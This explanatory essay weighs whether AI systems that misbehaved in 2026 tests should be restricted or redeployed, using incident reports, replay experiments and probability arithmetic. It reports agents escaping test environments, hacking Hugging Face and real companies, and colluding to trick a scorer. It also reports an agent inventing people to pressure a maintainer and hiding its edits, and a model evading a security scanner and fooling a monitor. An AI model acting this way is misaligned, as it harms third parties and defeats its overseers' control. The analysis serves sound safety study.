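# Should an AI system's past unsafe behaviour limit its future deployment?

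## The question and the 2026 incidents that raised it

When an AI system causes harm or acts beyond its permissions, its developer has to decide whether to leave it in use, limit it, change it or withdraw it. Customers, regulators and the public may want a say too. The question became practical in July 2026, when two models that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing escaped a closed test environment and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI withdrew one of the models within days and kept selling the other.

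An incident here is an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside its permissions. A model is the trained network, defined by its weights, the numbers it learned in training. A system, which is often confused with the model in everyday talk, is a model together with its instructions, tools, permissions and safeguards. Safeguards are measures outside the model's training that prevent, detect or stop unsafe actions, such as a second program that reads each request and blocks the dangerous ones. One model can therefore run inside two quite different systems, as GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that OpenAI kept on sale, did in the week of the break-in.

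### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to exploit software flaws. To measure the most that a model can do, the company had left off the filters that block high-risk cyber work in its public products, as OpenAI (2026) explained when it disclosed the incident on 21 July. The models ran as agents, so each running copy could use software tools and work through a long task by itself. The test environment had no direct connection to the internet.

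From 8 July some agents reached the internet anyway, and between 11 and 13 July they entered Hugging Face's live infrastructure. According to OpenAI's August technical report, they ran code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets for Hugging Face, gained administrator-level access to part of its computing infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose model was behind it. OpenAI did not make the connection until 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

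OpenAI also asked two outside groups, the AI evaluator METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) reports their finding that about 1,200 agents had exchanged some 70,000 messages on an improvised message board, and that around 700 of them went on to join the attack.

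The two accounts differ on what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI wrote that they were looking for the test's solutions. METR and Redwood, in a statement that Forlini quoted, said that the agents could already produce an answer for any task, and that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. The difference matters because a long joint effort to disguise cheating is worse to find in a model that somebody may want to use again than looking up answers, which is a familiar fault of trained models. OpenAI's review mentions attempts to tamper with logs, but it found little sign that the agents were trying to deceive human reviewers as well as the automatic graders.

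### What became of the two models

OpenAI's first statement called the more capable of the two a "pre-release model", which suggested that the company planned to release it. A week later OpenAI said the model was an internal research prototype that it had never intended to release and had since "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted". According to the technical report, the prototype was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had trained it for persistence and for collaboration with other agents, and it did most of the damage. By 23 July OpenAI had shut down all work with the prototype's family of models and secured their weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the prototype and the models derived from it.

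The trade publication The Stack called this mothballing in *OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face affected two other enterprise tech companies*. The word fits because the shutdown can be reversed. OpenAI kept the weights in restricted storage, and its report allows for switching models back on case by case, with network limits, monitoring and review. OpenAI also gave up little, since only a small number of its staff had ever used the prototype and no customer lost anything.

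GPT-5.6 Sol went on general release on Thursday 9 July, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 launches Thursday after a delay forced by the U.S. government*. Agents in the test had first got online the day before. Sol played a smaller part in the break-in. Agents running on it executed code on one of Hugging Face's workers, copied a few rows of private data into a public dataset and posted on the message board. Hugging Face's controls blocked one of them when it tried to extend its access further.

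OpenAI kept selling the model throughout. Its product page for developers, *GPT-5.6 Sol Model*, was still up after the incident. TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model’s demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* shows that the model was still in ChatGPT in late November, when OpenAI had just set 23 December 2026 as the date for removing it from ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex. OpenAI said it was retiring the model to free computing power for newer ones, as it generally does with models two generations old, and did not mention the July incident. One disappointed user quoted by TechRadar complained that Sol was the only model usable for cybersecurity research.

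OpenAI shelved the prototype and kept Sol on the market, but the two cases are not a controlled comparison. The models differed in how much they had done, in whether anyone was paying for them, and in whether a guarded system already existed around them. OpenAI emphasised the last difference, pointing out that the Sol agents in the test ran without the filters and had weaker safeguards than the Sol that customers use. It is less clear whether the test agents had the same weights as the customer model. OpenAI also speaks of "reduced cyber refusals", and a developer can get a model to refuse less either by instructing it differently or by training it further. Further training would have produced another version (a version is one saved state of a model's weights).

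### Other breaches during tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to review records of 141,006 test runs. It found six that had ended in real break-ins, at three organisations. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes them. In each case, Anthropic had given Claude a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the player must break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the company and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the connection open.

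Three Claude models were involved, and they behaved differently. Opus 4.7, the oldest, attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. In all four of its runs, the model's written reasoning eventually identified the company as real, but the model continued. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package. It wrote early in its reasoning that this would be unacceptable on the real internet, but then concluded that the internet it was using was simulated. An internal test model broke into a company's application, worked out that the company was not part of the exercise, and stopped. Anthropic was somewhat encouraged that the newest model behaved best, but warned that three isolated incidents are not an experiment.

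A second incident involving Mythos 5 occurred in a test that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran with internet access deliberately switched on. OpenAI had two further cases. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* reports that the company had paused a pre-release model that left its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. On 19 July, a separate internal model used material left over from the earlier attack to take administrator control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure.

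The table lists these breaches by OpenAI and Anthropic models. In every case where the developer described the test conditions, the model ran without the full safeguards of a public product.

| System | What it did | Who disclosed it | What happened to it afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal research prototype | Led the break-in at Hugging Face | Hugging Face, with the culprit unknown; then OpenAI | Withdrawn from all use; weights kept in restricted storage |
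| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | Joined the break-in at Hugging Face | OpenAI | Still sold; retirement from ChatGPT set for 23 December 2026, to free computing power |
| A second internal OpenAI model | Took administrator control of OpenAI research infrastructure | OpenAI | No release planned; OpenAI did not name it separately in describing what it shut down |
| A pre-release OpenAI model | Left its test environment and posted to GitHub | OpenAI, as reported by Axios | Paused |
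| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 | Broke into a company and extracted credentials and data | Anthropic | Anthropic's incident post announced no step against the model itself |
| Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package that ran on 15 real systems | Anthropic | Partners still had access on 31 August |
| Anthropic's internal test model | Broke into a company's application, then stopped | Anthropic | No release planned; the incident post announced no step against it |
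| Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, in a UK government test | Took unauthorised actions on the live internet | UK AI Security Institute | Partners still had access on 31 August |

The two models that OpenAI is known to have taken out of use had no outside customers. GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5 had outside users, who kept access to them. Anthropic mostly restricted activities instead of models. It stopped its cybersecurity evaluations and, for several weeks, its riskier training environments, then restarted most of this work with new monitoring. Eight rows are too few to prove that commercial value determines whether a model stays in use, but they raise the question of whether developers hold products and prototypes to the same standard.

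The list also depends on who searched for incidents. Three of these rows exist only because Anthropic searched its logs, and neither of the two organisations it managed to reach had noticed a break-in.

### Two different losses

When people say after such an event that "trust" has gone, they may mean the developer's confidence, which is its own belief that its system will behave safely, or trust in the developer, which is the willingness of others to depend on its competence and honesty. Either can exist without the other.

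Anthropic lost confidence in one of its models in February 2026, well before the summer's incidents, because of what its own staff saw during training. It was training Mythos Preview by reinforcement learning, a method in which the model tries things and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. Staff noticed that the model had begun to write notes to "the reviewer" in its code, on tasks where nobody had mentioned a reviewer, and that it was adding many caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company threw away three days of training, went back to an earlier version of the model and changed the training tasks.

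In July, OpenAI evidently still had confidence in GPT-5.6 Sol, as customers receive it, since it went on selling the model, but others were less sure of OpenAI. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) describes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dodging journalists' questions on the grounds that the company was still investigating. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked for "radical transparency" and for $100 million worth of computing resources to build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. Four days earlier, OpenAI's announcement had included his thanks for its collaboration. The two are consistent, because someone can find a company helpful in an emergency and still not want to rely on its account of how the emergency happened.

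Government action is a less clear example. In June the US administration held back the general release of GPT-5.6 over OpenAI's public objections, and it had earlier made Anthropic withdraw access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, although Anthropic had gone through a voluntary government review and added protections that officials asked for (MacRumors, *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna in Limited Preview*, 2026). These episodes show that outsiders can restrict a system even when its developer has full confidence in it. They don't quite show distrust of the developer, because an official might believe what a company says and still worry that others would misuse a powerful model.

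Trust also differs from trustworthiness, which means deserving trust whether or not one has it, and from reputation, which is what others expect of a party because of its known record. A company that reviews 141,006 test runs and publishes the bad ones may damage its reputation, but in that respect it is more trustworthy than a company that never checks.

A developer's confidence in its control over a system can also be misplaced. Control is the ability to prevent, notice and stop a system's unwanted actions, while perceived control is the belief that one has this ability. OpenAI described its test environment as "highly isolated", and Anthropic told Claude in writing that there was no internet access. Both companies believed what they said but were mistaken about their own equipment.

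### The argument for restriction

A restriction is any limit on a system's use, from closer monitoring to permanent withdrawal. Redeployment is putting a system back into use after a pause or a withdrawal. The case for restricting a system because of a past incident, or for refusing its redeployment, can be set out in four premises:

1. The incident is evidence of a lasting disposition.
2. The system now proposed for use is the same in the relevant respect.
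3. The remaining risk is too great for the benefit and the control available.
4. The developer's assurance that the fault is fixed is not enough.

If all four hold, the system should be restricted, and how severely depends mostly on the third. The argument uses past behaviour only to predict what the system will do next, not as grounds for punishment. Anyone who thinks a developer's lost trust is a reason for restriction, whatever the system would do, needs a different argument.

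A disposition is a model's tendency to act in a certain way when circumstances allow it, and a lasting one outlives the occasion that revealed it. In its technical report, OpenAI called the incident an outlier that needed a rare combination of impossible tasks, very long working times and messages from other agents. The figures support the claim that circumstances mattered. About 22 per cent of the test's tasks (198 of 898) have never been solved by any model, and these account for 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board. Yet OpenAI also found that probing of off-limits infrastructure had become more frequent over part of the prototype's training, and that training had rewarded such behaviour when it worked. A habit that training has strengthened fits the first premise, even if it appears only in unusual circumstances.

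On 30 July, Anthropic judged its own incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model. On 31 August, it also named two faults in the models: a tendency to bend evidence towards a convenient conclusion, and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. It had already described both in the safety documents for earlier models. That makes it harder to blame the incidents entirely on an internet connection left open by mistake, though Anthropic still thinks the faulty set-up contributed.

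The second premise depends on the phrase "relevant respect", which refers to whatever feature of the system produced the incident. If that feature is in the weights, the public Sol may share it with the tested Sol, and new instructions or filters would not remove it. If the incident happened because the tested Sol lacked safeguards that the public one has, the two systems differ in the relevant respect.

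OpenAI stopped both the prototype and the models derived from it, which makes sense only if a derived model might inherit the fault. But when it disclosed that the internal model behind the breach of 19 July came from the same family as Astra, its next major release, it stressed that the two had gone through different post-training, the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behaviour. These two positions are consistent if the fault arises in post-training, but hard to reconcile if it arises earlier, in something the whole family shares.

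In the third premise, remaining risk means the chance and severity of further harm once every planned safeguard is in place. Let p be the probability that one use of the system leads to a serious unsafe act, h the harm that such an act does, and b the benefit of one use. In its simplest form, the premise is that p × h is greater than b. Control reduces p × h because prevention lowers p, and noticing and stopping an action early lowers h.

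After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the public product's instructions and surrounding software. This is good evidence that safeguards matter, though it comes from OpenAI's own preliminary experiments. It does not settle the premise, because a ratio gives neither p nor h. If one run in 50 went wrong without the safeguards and one in 5,000 with them, a product with a million such runs a day would still have 200 failures daily. Ordinary customers rarely set tasks like those in ExploitGym, so the true figure, which nobody has published, is probably far lower. Until someone has tried hard to break the safeguards, any estimate of p that assumes they will work is based on perceived control.

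An assurance, in the fourth premise, is the developer's statement that it has found and repaired the fault. Marcus argues in *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace* that developers patch each problem after it appears, and that a patch doesn't guarantee how future models will behave. Such a guarantee is too much to require before redeployment, since no one can guarantee how an aircraft or a surgeon will perform either. It is reasonable to require a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Unlike an assurance, a safety case sets out steps that an outsider can check. OpenAI allowed some outside checking. METR and Redwood read about 1,300 agent transcripts, mostly from a single week in July, but they were studying how the agents had behaved rather than testing whether the repairs work.

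## What one incident shows about a system

The first premise of the argument for restriction is that an incident is evidence of a lasting disposition. An incident is nearly always at least weak evidence of one, since a model that tends to act dangerously will cause more incidents than one that doesn't. It is strong evidence only if little else could have caused the same event, and many other things could have caused the incidents of 2026.

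### Four possible causes

One possible cause of an incident is the model's disposition. Another is the task, which may have had no permitted solution or left out a limit that seemed too obvious to state. A tester may also have switched off safeguards, as OpenAI had before the Hugging Face break-in. Or the model's environment may have differed from what its developer believed, as when Anthropic wrongly thought an internet connection was closed.

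*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) applies to AI the method of aviation accident investigators, who look for a chain of causes. Two of its examples show why the cause of an incident matters when deciding whether to restrict a system. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok started bringing up South African politics in unrelated conversations after someone changed its standing instructions. A developer can reverse a change like that without altering the model. A month earlier, OpenAI's GPT-4o had become excessively flattering after an update. OpenAI's best guess was that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had combined badly. That fault was in the model's weights, and even OpenAI was unsure how it had got there.

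An investigator can tell the causes apart by changing one thing about the incident, keeping everything else the same, and seeing whether the model still misbehaves. In September Anthropic (2026) published experiments of this kind on its own models' break-ins. The researchers cut off the record of an incident just before a harmful step, changed a detail, and had the model continue from there many times.

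Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. In unaltered replays of the incident, it acted against the company about 69 per cent of the time. Adding a record showing that the company was a real business that had existed for years made almost no difference (67 per cent). A notice on the company's system saying that access was not permitted cut the figure to 23 per cent, and in nearly all of those cases the model read material without altering anything. A firm note from the operator cut the figure to zero. The original instructions did not say which systems were off limits, so the task explains much of this incident. The model also contributed, because the question of whether it had permission came up in only 1.5 per cent of replays.

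Mythos 5 looked worse. Just before it committed to publishing its malicious package, the researchers gave it clearer signs that the internet around it was real. The share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it still went ahead in about 45 per cent of replays, as before. Telling it outright that the machine was live on the public internet did stop it from using its original route. Reminding it of the task's limits immediately before the step stopped it in 90 per cent of replays, but in only 40 per cent when three turns of its own work came in between.

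The researchers also replayed the records with other models. At the point where Mythos 5 committed to its plan, it held back in about 23 per cent of replays, while most other Claude models held back more than half the time and two always did. The situation was identical, so the difference came from the models, although the others were continuing another model's work and may have found the plan easier to drop. On the Opus 4.7 record, the original model was again the least likely to hold back, but the gap was smaller. Opus 4.7 held back in 17 per cent of replays and most of the others in 20 to 41 per cent. Many models would have gone wrong where Opus 4.7 did, but fewer where Mythos 5 did.

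Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in the same post, in which the environment played a larger part. In January an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its practice target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command for giving up did not work. The model tried seven more times, and in the meantime it found a way into a third party's machine and read one person's private information.

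Anthropic believes that none of these incidents would have happened if the tests had been sealed off from the internet, and it found that the filters on its public products would have blocked the first three. Each incident therefore had several causes, and removing one might have prevented it. Comparing this model with others in the same position is more useful for assessing the first premise than asking which cause was the real one.

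Very few people can make that comparison. Ezell and colleagues say an investigator needs logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system and access to it, and details of the tools it used. Public incident databases rely on voluntary reports and usually lack the model's written reasoning, so a customer or regulator mostly has to accept the developer's account. Even an honest account can be wrong. In July, Anthropic said that Claude attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. It now says it should not have made such a strong claim based on what Claude wrote. METR has agreed to investigate the four incidents independently, with access to Anthropic's records and staff.

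### How far one incident should move an estimate

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how these considerations fit together. The numbers here are invented. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance, before anything has gone wrong, that a model has a dangerous disposition. If it has one, the chance of an incident over some period is 50 per cent. If it doesn't, the chance is 5 per cent, because a bad task, missing safeguards or a faulty environment can cause an incident without any help from the model's disposition. After one incident, the probability of the disposition is

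(0.10 × 0.50) / (0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.05 / 0.095 ≈ 53 per cent.

A single incident has raised the estimated probability that the model has this disposition from 10 per cent to 53 per cent. That's a large change, but it still leaves a 47 per cent chance that the model doesn't have it.

This result depends mostly on the assumption that a sound model would cause an incident only 5 per cent of the time. If the test was so badly designed that the figure was 40 per cent, the same calculation gives only 12 per cent, barely more than at the start. This is why developers stress the faulty set-up after an incident, and why their claim is worth checking.

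Now suppose the developer runs ten more tests, each with a 20 per cent chance of exposing the disposition if the model has it, and the model passes them all. A model with the disposition would pass all ten with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent, while a model without it would always pass. The results therefore lower the probability that the model has the disposition from 53 to about 11 per cent, nearly back to its level before the incident.

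They do this only if the model behaves in tests as it does elsewhere. If it recognises tests and behaves well in them, each test might have only a 2 per cent chance of exposing the disposition. The model would then pass all ten with probability 0.98¹⁰, about 82 per cent, and the estimate would stay near 48 per cent. The developer would need about 110 clean results from these weaker tests to get the reassurance that ten gave before. Even that figure assumes each test has an independent chance of exposing the disposition. If the model recognises every test of a certain type, running more of that type provides no further reassurance.

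There is some evidence that models recognise tests. The trade publication Forkast reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found GPT-5.6 Sol remarking that it was being tested for alignment in 16 per cent of samples, compared with 43 per cent for a version of the earlier GPT-5.5. The drop may mean that Sol recognises fewer tests, or that it recognises as many but writes about them less.

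Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. Anthropic built a simulated hacking exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted limits. In 82 per cent of 150 runs, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, such as planting malicious software or deceiving a person. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31 and 33 per cent of runs. In every harmful run, the model had correctly treated the situation as fake in some way. These rates may therefore overstate how often the models would cause harm when they know the stakes are real, and Anthropic adds that its automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. But Mythos 5 had also called the real internet a simulation, and a model that behaves recklessly whenever it thinks nothing is real is safe only if it can distinguish real situations from simulated ones.

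The rule of three is a rougher method that avoids guessing at priors. If n independent trials produce no failures, the true failure rate is below about 3/n, with 95 per cent confidence. The rule works because a system with failure rate p passes all n trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when p is roughly 3/n. Three hundred trials without a failure put the upper limit at about 1 per cent. To support a claim that a system fails less than once in 5,000 uses, a developer needs about 15,000 trials without a failure.

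The trials have to resemble the use that the claim is about, so running one scenario 15,000 times would not be enough. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and other AI-controlled machines, warns that good average results can hide rare failures, and that evidence about one configuration can't be assumed to hold after a material change. Adding or removing filters is such a change. Tests that find no failures in a model with its filters on therefore reveal little about the model without them, and an incident without the filters is weak evidence about how often the filtered product will fail.

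### The UK government's 122 runs

The best available comparison of several models in one dangerous setting came about by accident. In late July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was comparing two simulated computer networks, one older and one new, in which an AI agent has to find a protected piece of data. It tested seven models on them in a total of 122 runs. AISI switched off the filters that block dangerous cyber work, as OpenAI did in its own test, and also gave the models open internet access.

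On 28 July the institute's security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of the test machines. They stopped every run within about an hour and also withdrew internal access to the most capable models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) states that in 10 of the 122 runs, agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. When someone objected in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. AISI published its findings on 4 August, and Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) notes that a second testing organisation reported similar behaviour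 the same day.

AISI published the number of runs for the two models involved, which makes it possible to compare rates.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The programmer Simon Willison (2026) thought the set-up explained the result, writing that attacks on real targets were "entirely unsurprising" given open internet access and no filters. AISI accepts part of this. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe the task had no solution within the rules. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone, and nobody was watching the runs live. But AISI also found runs in which the agent misbehaved even though it had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

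Willison's explanation also doesn't explain the first two rows of the table. Both models had open internet access and no filters, yet Mythos 5 misbehaved in about one run in five and Sol in one run in 35. If a faulty set-up were the only cause, the two rates should be closer.

There are reasons not to rely too heavily on the gap. Most of the 19 actions belong to one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, so they amount to far fewer than 19 separate pieces of evidence. The runs weren't independent either, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. If Mythos 5 happened to receive most of the faulty instructions, part of the difference would come from the task.

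The agent's written reasoning about its surroundings may be more informative than the number of actions it took. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the agent thought GitHub was probably "genuinely real" but apparently concluded that the developers it was deceiving were part of the test. Anthropic saw the same reasoning in its own simulation. In 24 per cent of its harmful runs there, Mythos 5 accepted that the infrastructure was real but decided that the people were bots or actors. A habit of reasoning that appears in tests run by two organisations is better evidence of a lasting disposition than a long list of actions from one incident.

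### Why a clean record may mean little

The last row of the table does not show that the other five models are safe, because each had few runs. If their 44 runs were split evenly, each model had about nine. A model with Mythos 5's incident rate would get through nine runs without an incident about 12 per cent of the time, and one with Sol's rate would do so about 77 per cent of the time. Nine runs without an incident are therefore mild evidence that a model is safer than Mythos 5 and almost no evidence that it is safer than Sol.

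A system's record of incidents also depends on how thoroughly people search for them. The January break-in by the early version of Opus 4.6 remained unknown until August. Anthropic's first search missed it, and the company found it while gathering records for METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude read the 9.2 million that an automatic scan flagged, and found nothing else as serious.

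Even a thorough search may miss the worst case. Anthropic tested one of its existing monitoring systems on the Mythos 5 incident, using another model to read the records afterwards. It flagged only about 1 per cent of the actions, because Mythos 5's written reasoning had led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. Without that reasoning, it flagged about half.

Milder misbehaviour seems to be universal. In July AISI looked for cheating in its cyber tests, which it defines as going outside a task's limits or breaking its rules to reach the goal, and found that every model it checked had tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that there were five models and gives a rate of 14.1 per cent for one of them, GPT-5.4. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* treats the institute's figures as lower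 bounds, since its monitor may miss cases. Asking the models was little help, since they called their own cheating wrong less than half the time, and often they had written nothing about it while working. More capable models did not cheat consistently more or less than others, and AISI attributed the differences between models to how developers had trained them.

If every model has a disposition, an incident in one of them reveals little new. It may only show which model someone happened to catch. Restricting that model could even raise the risk if its users move to another that has the same fault and has had less scrutiny. This objection applies only partly to Mythos 5, because it did worse than other models under the same conditions, both in AISI's runs and in most of Anthropic's simulations. A known incident in one model, with no information about the others, would not show that the model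 was worse than they were.

### OpenAI's long-horizon model

In the spring of 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. The company had designed the model to work alone for very long periods, and let a limited number of its staff use it under monitoring. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the model misbehaved and how the company paused and later resumed its use.

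When earlier models met a restriction, they usually stopped and reported back, but this one often kept looking for a way round. In one case it was told to post some results only to Slack, the company's internal messaging service. The rules of the public benchmark it was working on required participants to submit results on GitHub. The model followed those rules instead, and spent an hour finding a way out of its closed environment to do so. In another case it tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a security scanner blocked the attempt, the model evaded the scanner and told the user it was doing so.

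OpenAI paused internal access. Its safeguards had mostly judged one action at a time, but a long-running model can reach a forbidden result through steps that each look acceptable. The company built new tests from the failures it had seen. It trained the model further, particularly to remember its instructions over long tasks, because it had found that its models tended to lose track of them. It built a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. It also made the model's past actions easier for users to see.

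OpenAI tested the new monitoring by rerunning the model in a small set of recreated situations where it had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited internal access. By 20 July, several weeks later, it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

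This redeployment was more careful than most of the cases from that summer, and OpenAI was candid about some of the evidence's weaknesses. A replay can't reproduce the original situation exactly, and the model's choices are partly random. If the model doesn't repeat the unwanted action, the fault may be gone or may just not have appeared that time. OpenAI replayed only a small set of situations and didn't report how many actions the safeguards caught or missed. It also chose situations it already knew about, which new safeguards are most likely to handle.

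OpenAI made the severity judgements itself, and at least one is open to question. Among the "low-severity" misses was a command that would have shut down every process the model had permission to stop on the machine it was using. It did no damage only because it happened to time out, and a severity judgement should consider what the command would have done if it had run. In another miss, the model, for no good reason, explored other running machines and tried unsuccessfully to enter some belonging to other employees.

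The weeks of use after redeployment are hard to weigh because the rule of three depends on the number of trials, and OpenAI gave only a length of time. A few dozen sessions without an incident would still be consistent with a failure rate of several per cent, while tens of thousands would be strong evidence of a much lower rate.

OpenAI's replay also did not directly test the first premise. It measured whether the safeguards caught bad actions, which bears on control, but not whether the model still tended to attempt them. The actions the safeguards missed suggest that to some extent it did. OpenAI could still be right to restore access if the monitoring is good enough for use by a small number of its own staff, but that would not show that the further training had made the model a different system for this purpose.

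### Learning from deployment

OpenAI's tests had missed these faults, and limited use had revealed them. OpenAI argued that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do. Anthropic's experience supports this. Its checks before release gave no warning of misalignment as severe as that of Mythos 5, because it had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of reality with signs of simulation and had no permitted solution. It has since added one and expects that other gaps remain.

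Critics had objected to this approach well before the long-horizon model. In March 2025 OpenAI published a defence of "iterative deployment", which means releasing systems, learning from how people use them and then improving the safety measures. *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) collected the responses. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, said that gradual release could expose the world to harmful behaviour before anyone had fixed it, and called the approach "reckless experimenting on the public". Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative pointed out that iterative deployment works best when each release differs only slightly from the last, and doubted that OpenAI's releases would.

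Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, supported gradual release and considered the company's cautious launch of GPT-2 in 2019 a good example of it. But he objected to what he saw as a shift in the burden of proof, under which a developer keeps releasing models unless someone has overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. That would be a poor rule after an incident too, because a single incident is rarely overwhelming evidence, as the 53 per cent in the example shows.

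Some arithmetic supports Chaudhry's objection. Suppose a fault appears once in every 1,000 uses. A hundred tests would find it less than 10 per cent of the time. A developer needs about 3,000 uses for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it, and the fault will occur three times on average in that many uses. Deployment can reveal a fault only by letting it happen. If someone is watching and can stop the model at the first sign, the result may be a single failed attempt. Without anyone watching, the developer may learn of the fault from the people it harmed.

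The long-horizon model's first deployment addressed much of this objection, because the users were OpenAI's own staff and the company could pause the model. But even this deployment, which OpenAI regarded as internal, affected outsiders. Other participants in the public benchmark saw the model's unauthorised GitHub submission before OpenAI withdrew it, and six later record-setting entries built on its method. This did no harm and probably helped the other participants.

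Tests can also put outsiders at risk. AISI released no product in July, but its agents sent malicious files to real people who had not agreed to take part. AISI says that in several cases the margin between success and failure was small, and that human vigilance made the difference. It is now restricting internet access in these tests and adding monitoring that can block an action as it happens. A limited redeployment after an incident needs at least these safeguards, because the developer already knows one way the system can go wrong.

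## When a changed model is still the same system

Developers usually change a system before putting it back into use, by adding a filter, training the model further, or replacing it with a new one. The second premise of the argument for restriction is that the proposed system is the same, in the relevant respect, as the one that caused the incident. Only some of these changes make that premise false, so a developer or regulator needs a way to tell which ones do.

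### Weights, base, method, safeguards and name

The narrowest criterion treats two models as the same system only if their weights are identical. This criterion is exact, but a few more hours of training change the weights without necessarily removing a fault. Identical weights can also run inside systems that carry very different risks. For example, after retrospective testing, OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in.

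A broader criterion counts models as the same system if they share a base model, which is the network after its first and longest stage of training and before post-training. OpenAI came close to applying this criterion in July, when it stopped both its prototype and the models derived from it. This is a sensible precaution while nobody knows where a fault lies, but it would be too broad as a permanent rule. A developer may build several products on one base, and would lose them all over a fault that only one acquired later.

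Two models can also share a training method. OpenAI found that training had rewarded its prototype for probing off-limits infrastructure when the probing worked, and the same rewards could produce the same habit in a new model that shares none of the prototype's weights. But developers adjust their methods with every model. OpenAI attributes the better alignment of GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released in September, to changes throughout training, from the mix of initial training data to the grading in reinforcement learning. An outsider can't tell from such a description whether the reward that encouraged the probing is gone.

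Safeguards and permissions are easier to describe than the model itself. OpenAI's *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), a safety document released with GPT-5.2, describes the company's safety measures as largely the same as those for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. A customer can learn something from this about how the model is controlled, but little about how it behaves, and it may attempt things that the earlier models never did.

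Product names are an unreliable guide to whether a model is still the same system, though most people go by them. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September, and a month later it published safety results for a different model, GPT-6.1 Terra, in its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Avoiding everything numbered 6.1 would therefore have excluded Terra as well as the shelved model. Names can also stay the same when models change. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) announced an October update to two models that kept their old names, and OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists another update to Luna on 29 October. Someone who had tested Luna in September could not assume that the results still held in November.

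### Asking whether the cause is still there

Each of these features matters only because it might carry the cause of an incident from one system to the next. Under a causal criterion, a system counts as the same if whatever caused the incident is still present. This criterion suits an argument that uses past behaviour only to predict future behaviour, since a tendency in the weights, for example, will remain after the system is renamed.

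The criterion also allows for degrees, which a comparison of names or files does not. In the invented example of the previous section, one incident raised the probability of a dangerous disposition to 53 per cent. Suppose the developer then retrains the model, and that retraining of this kind removes such a disposition 60 per cent of the time. The probability that the retrained model still has it is

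0.53 × 0.40 ≈ 21 per cent,

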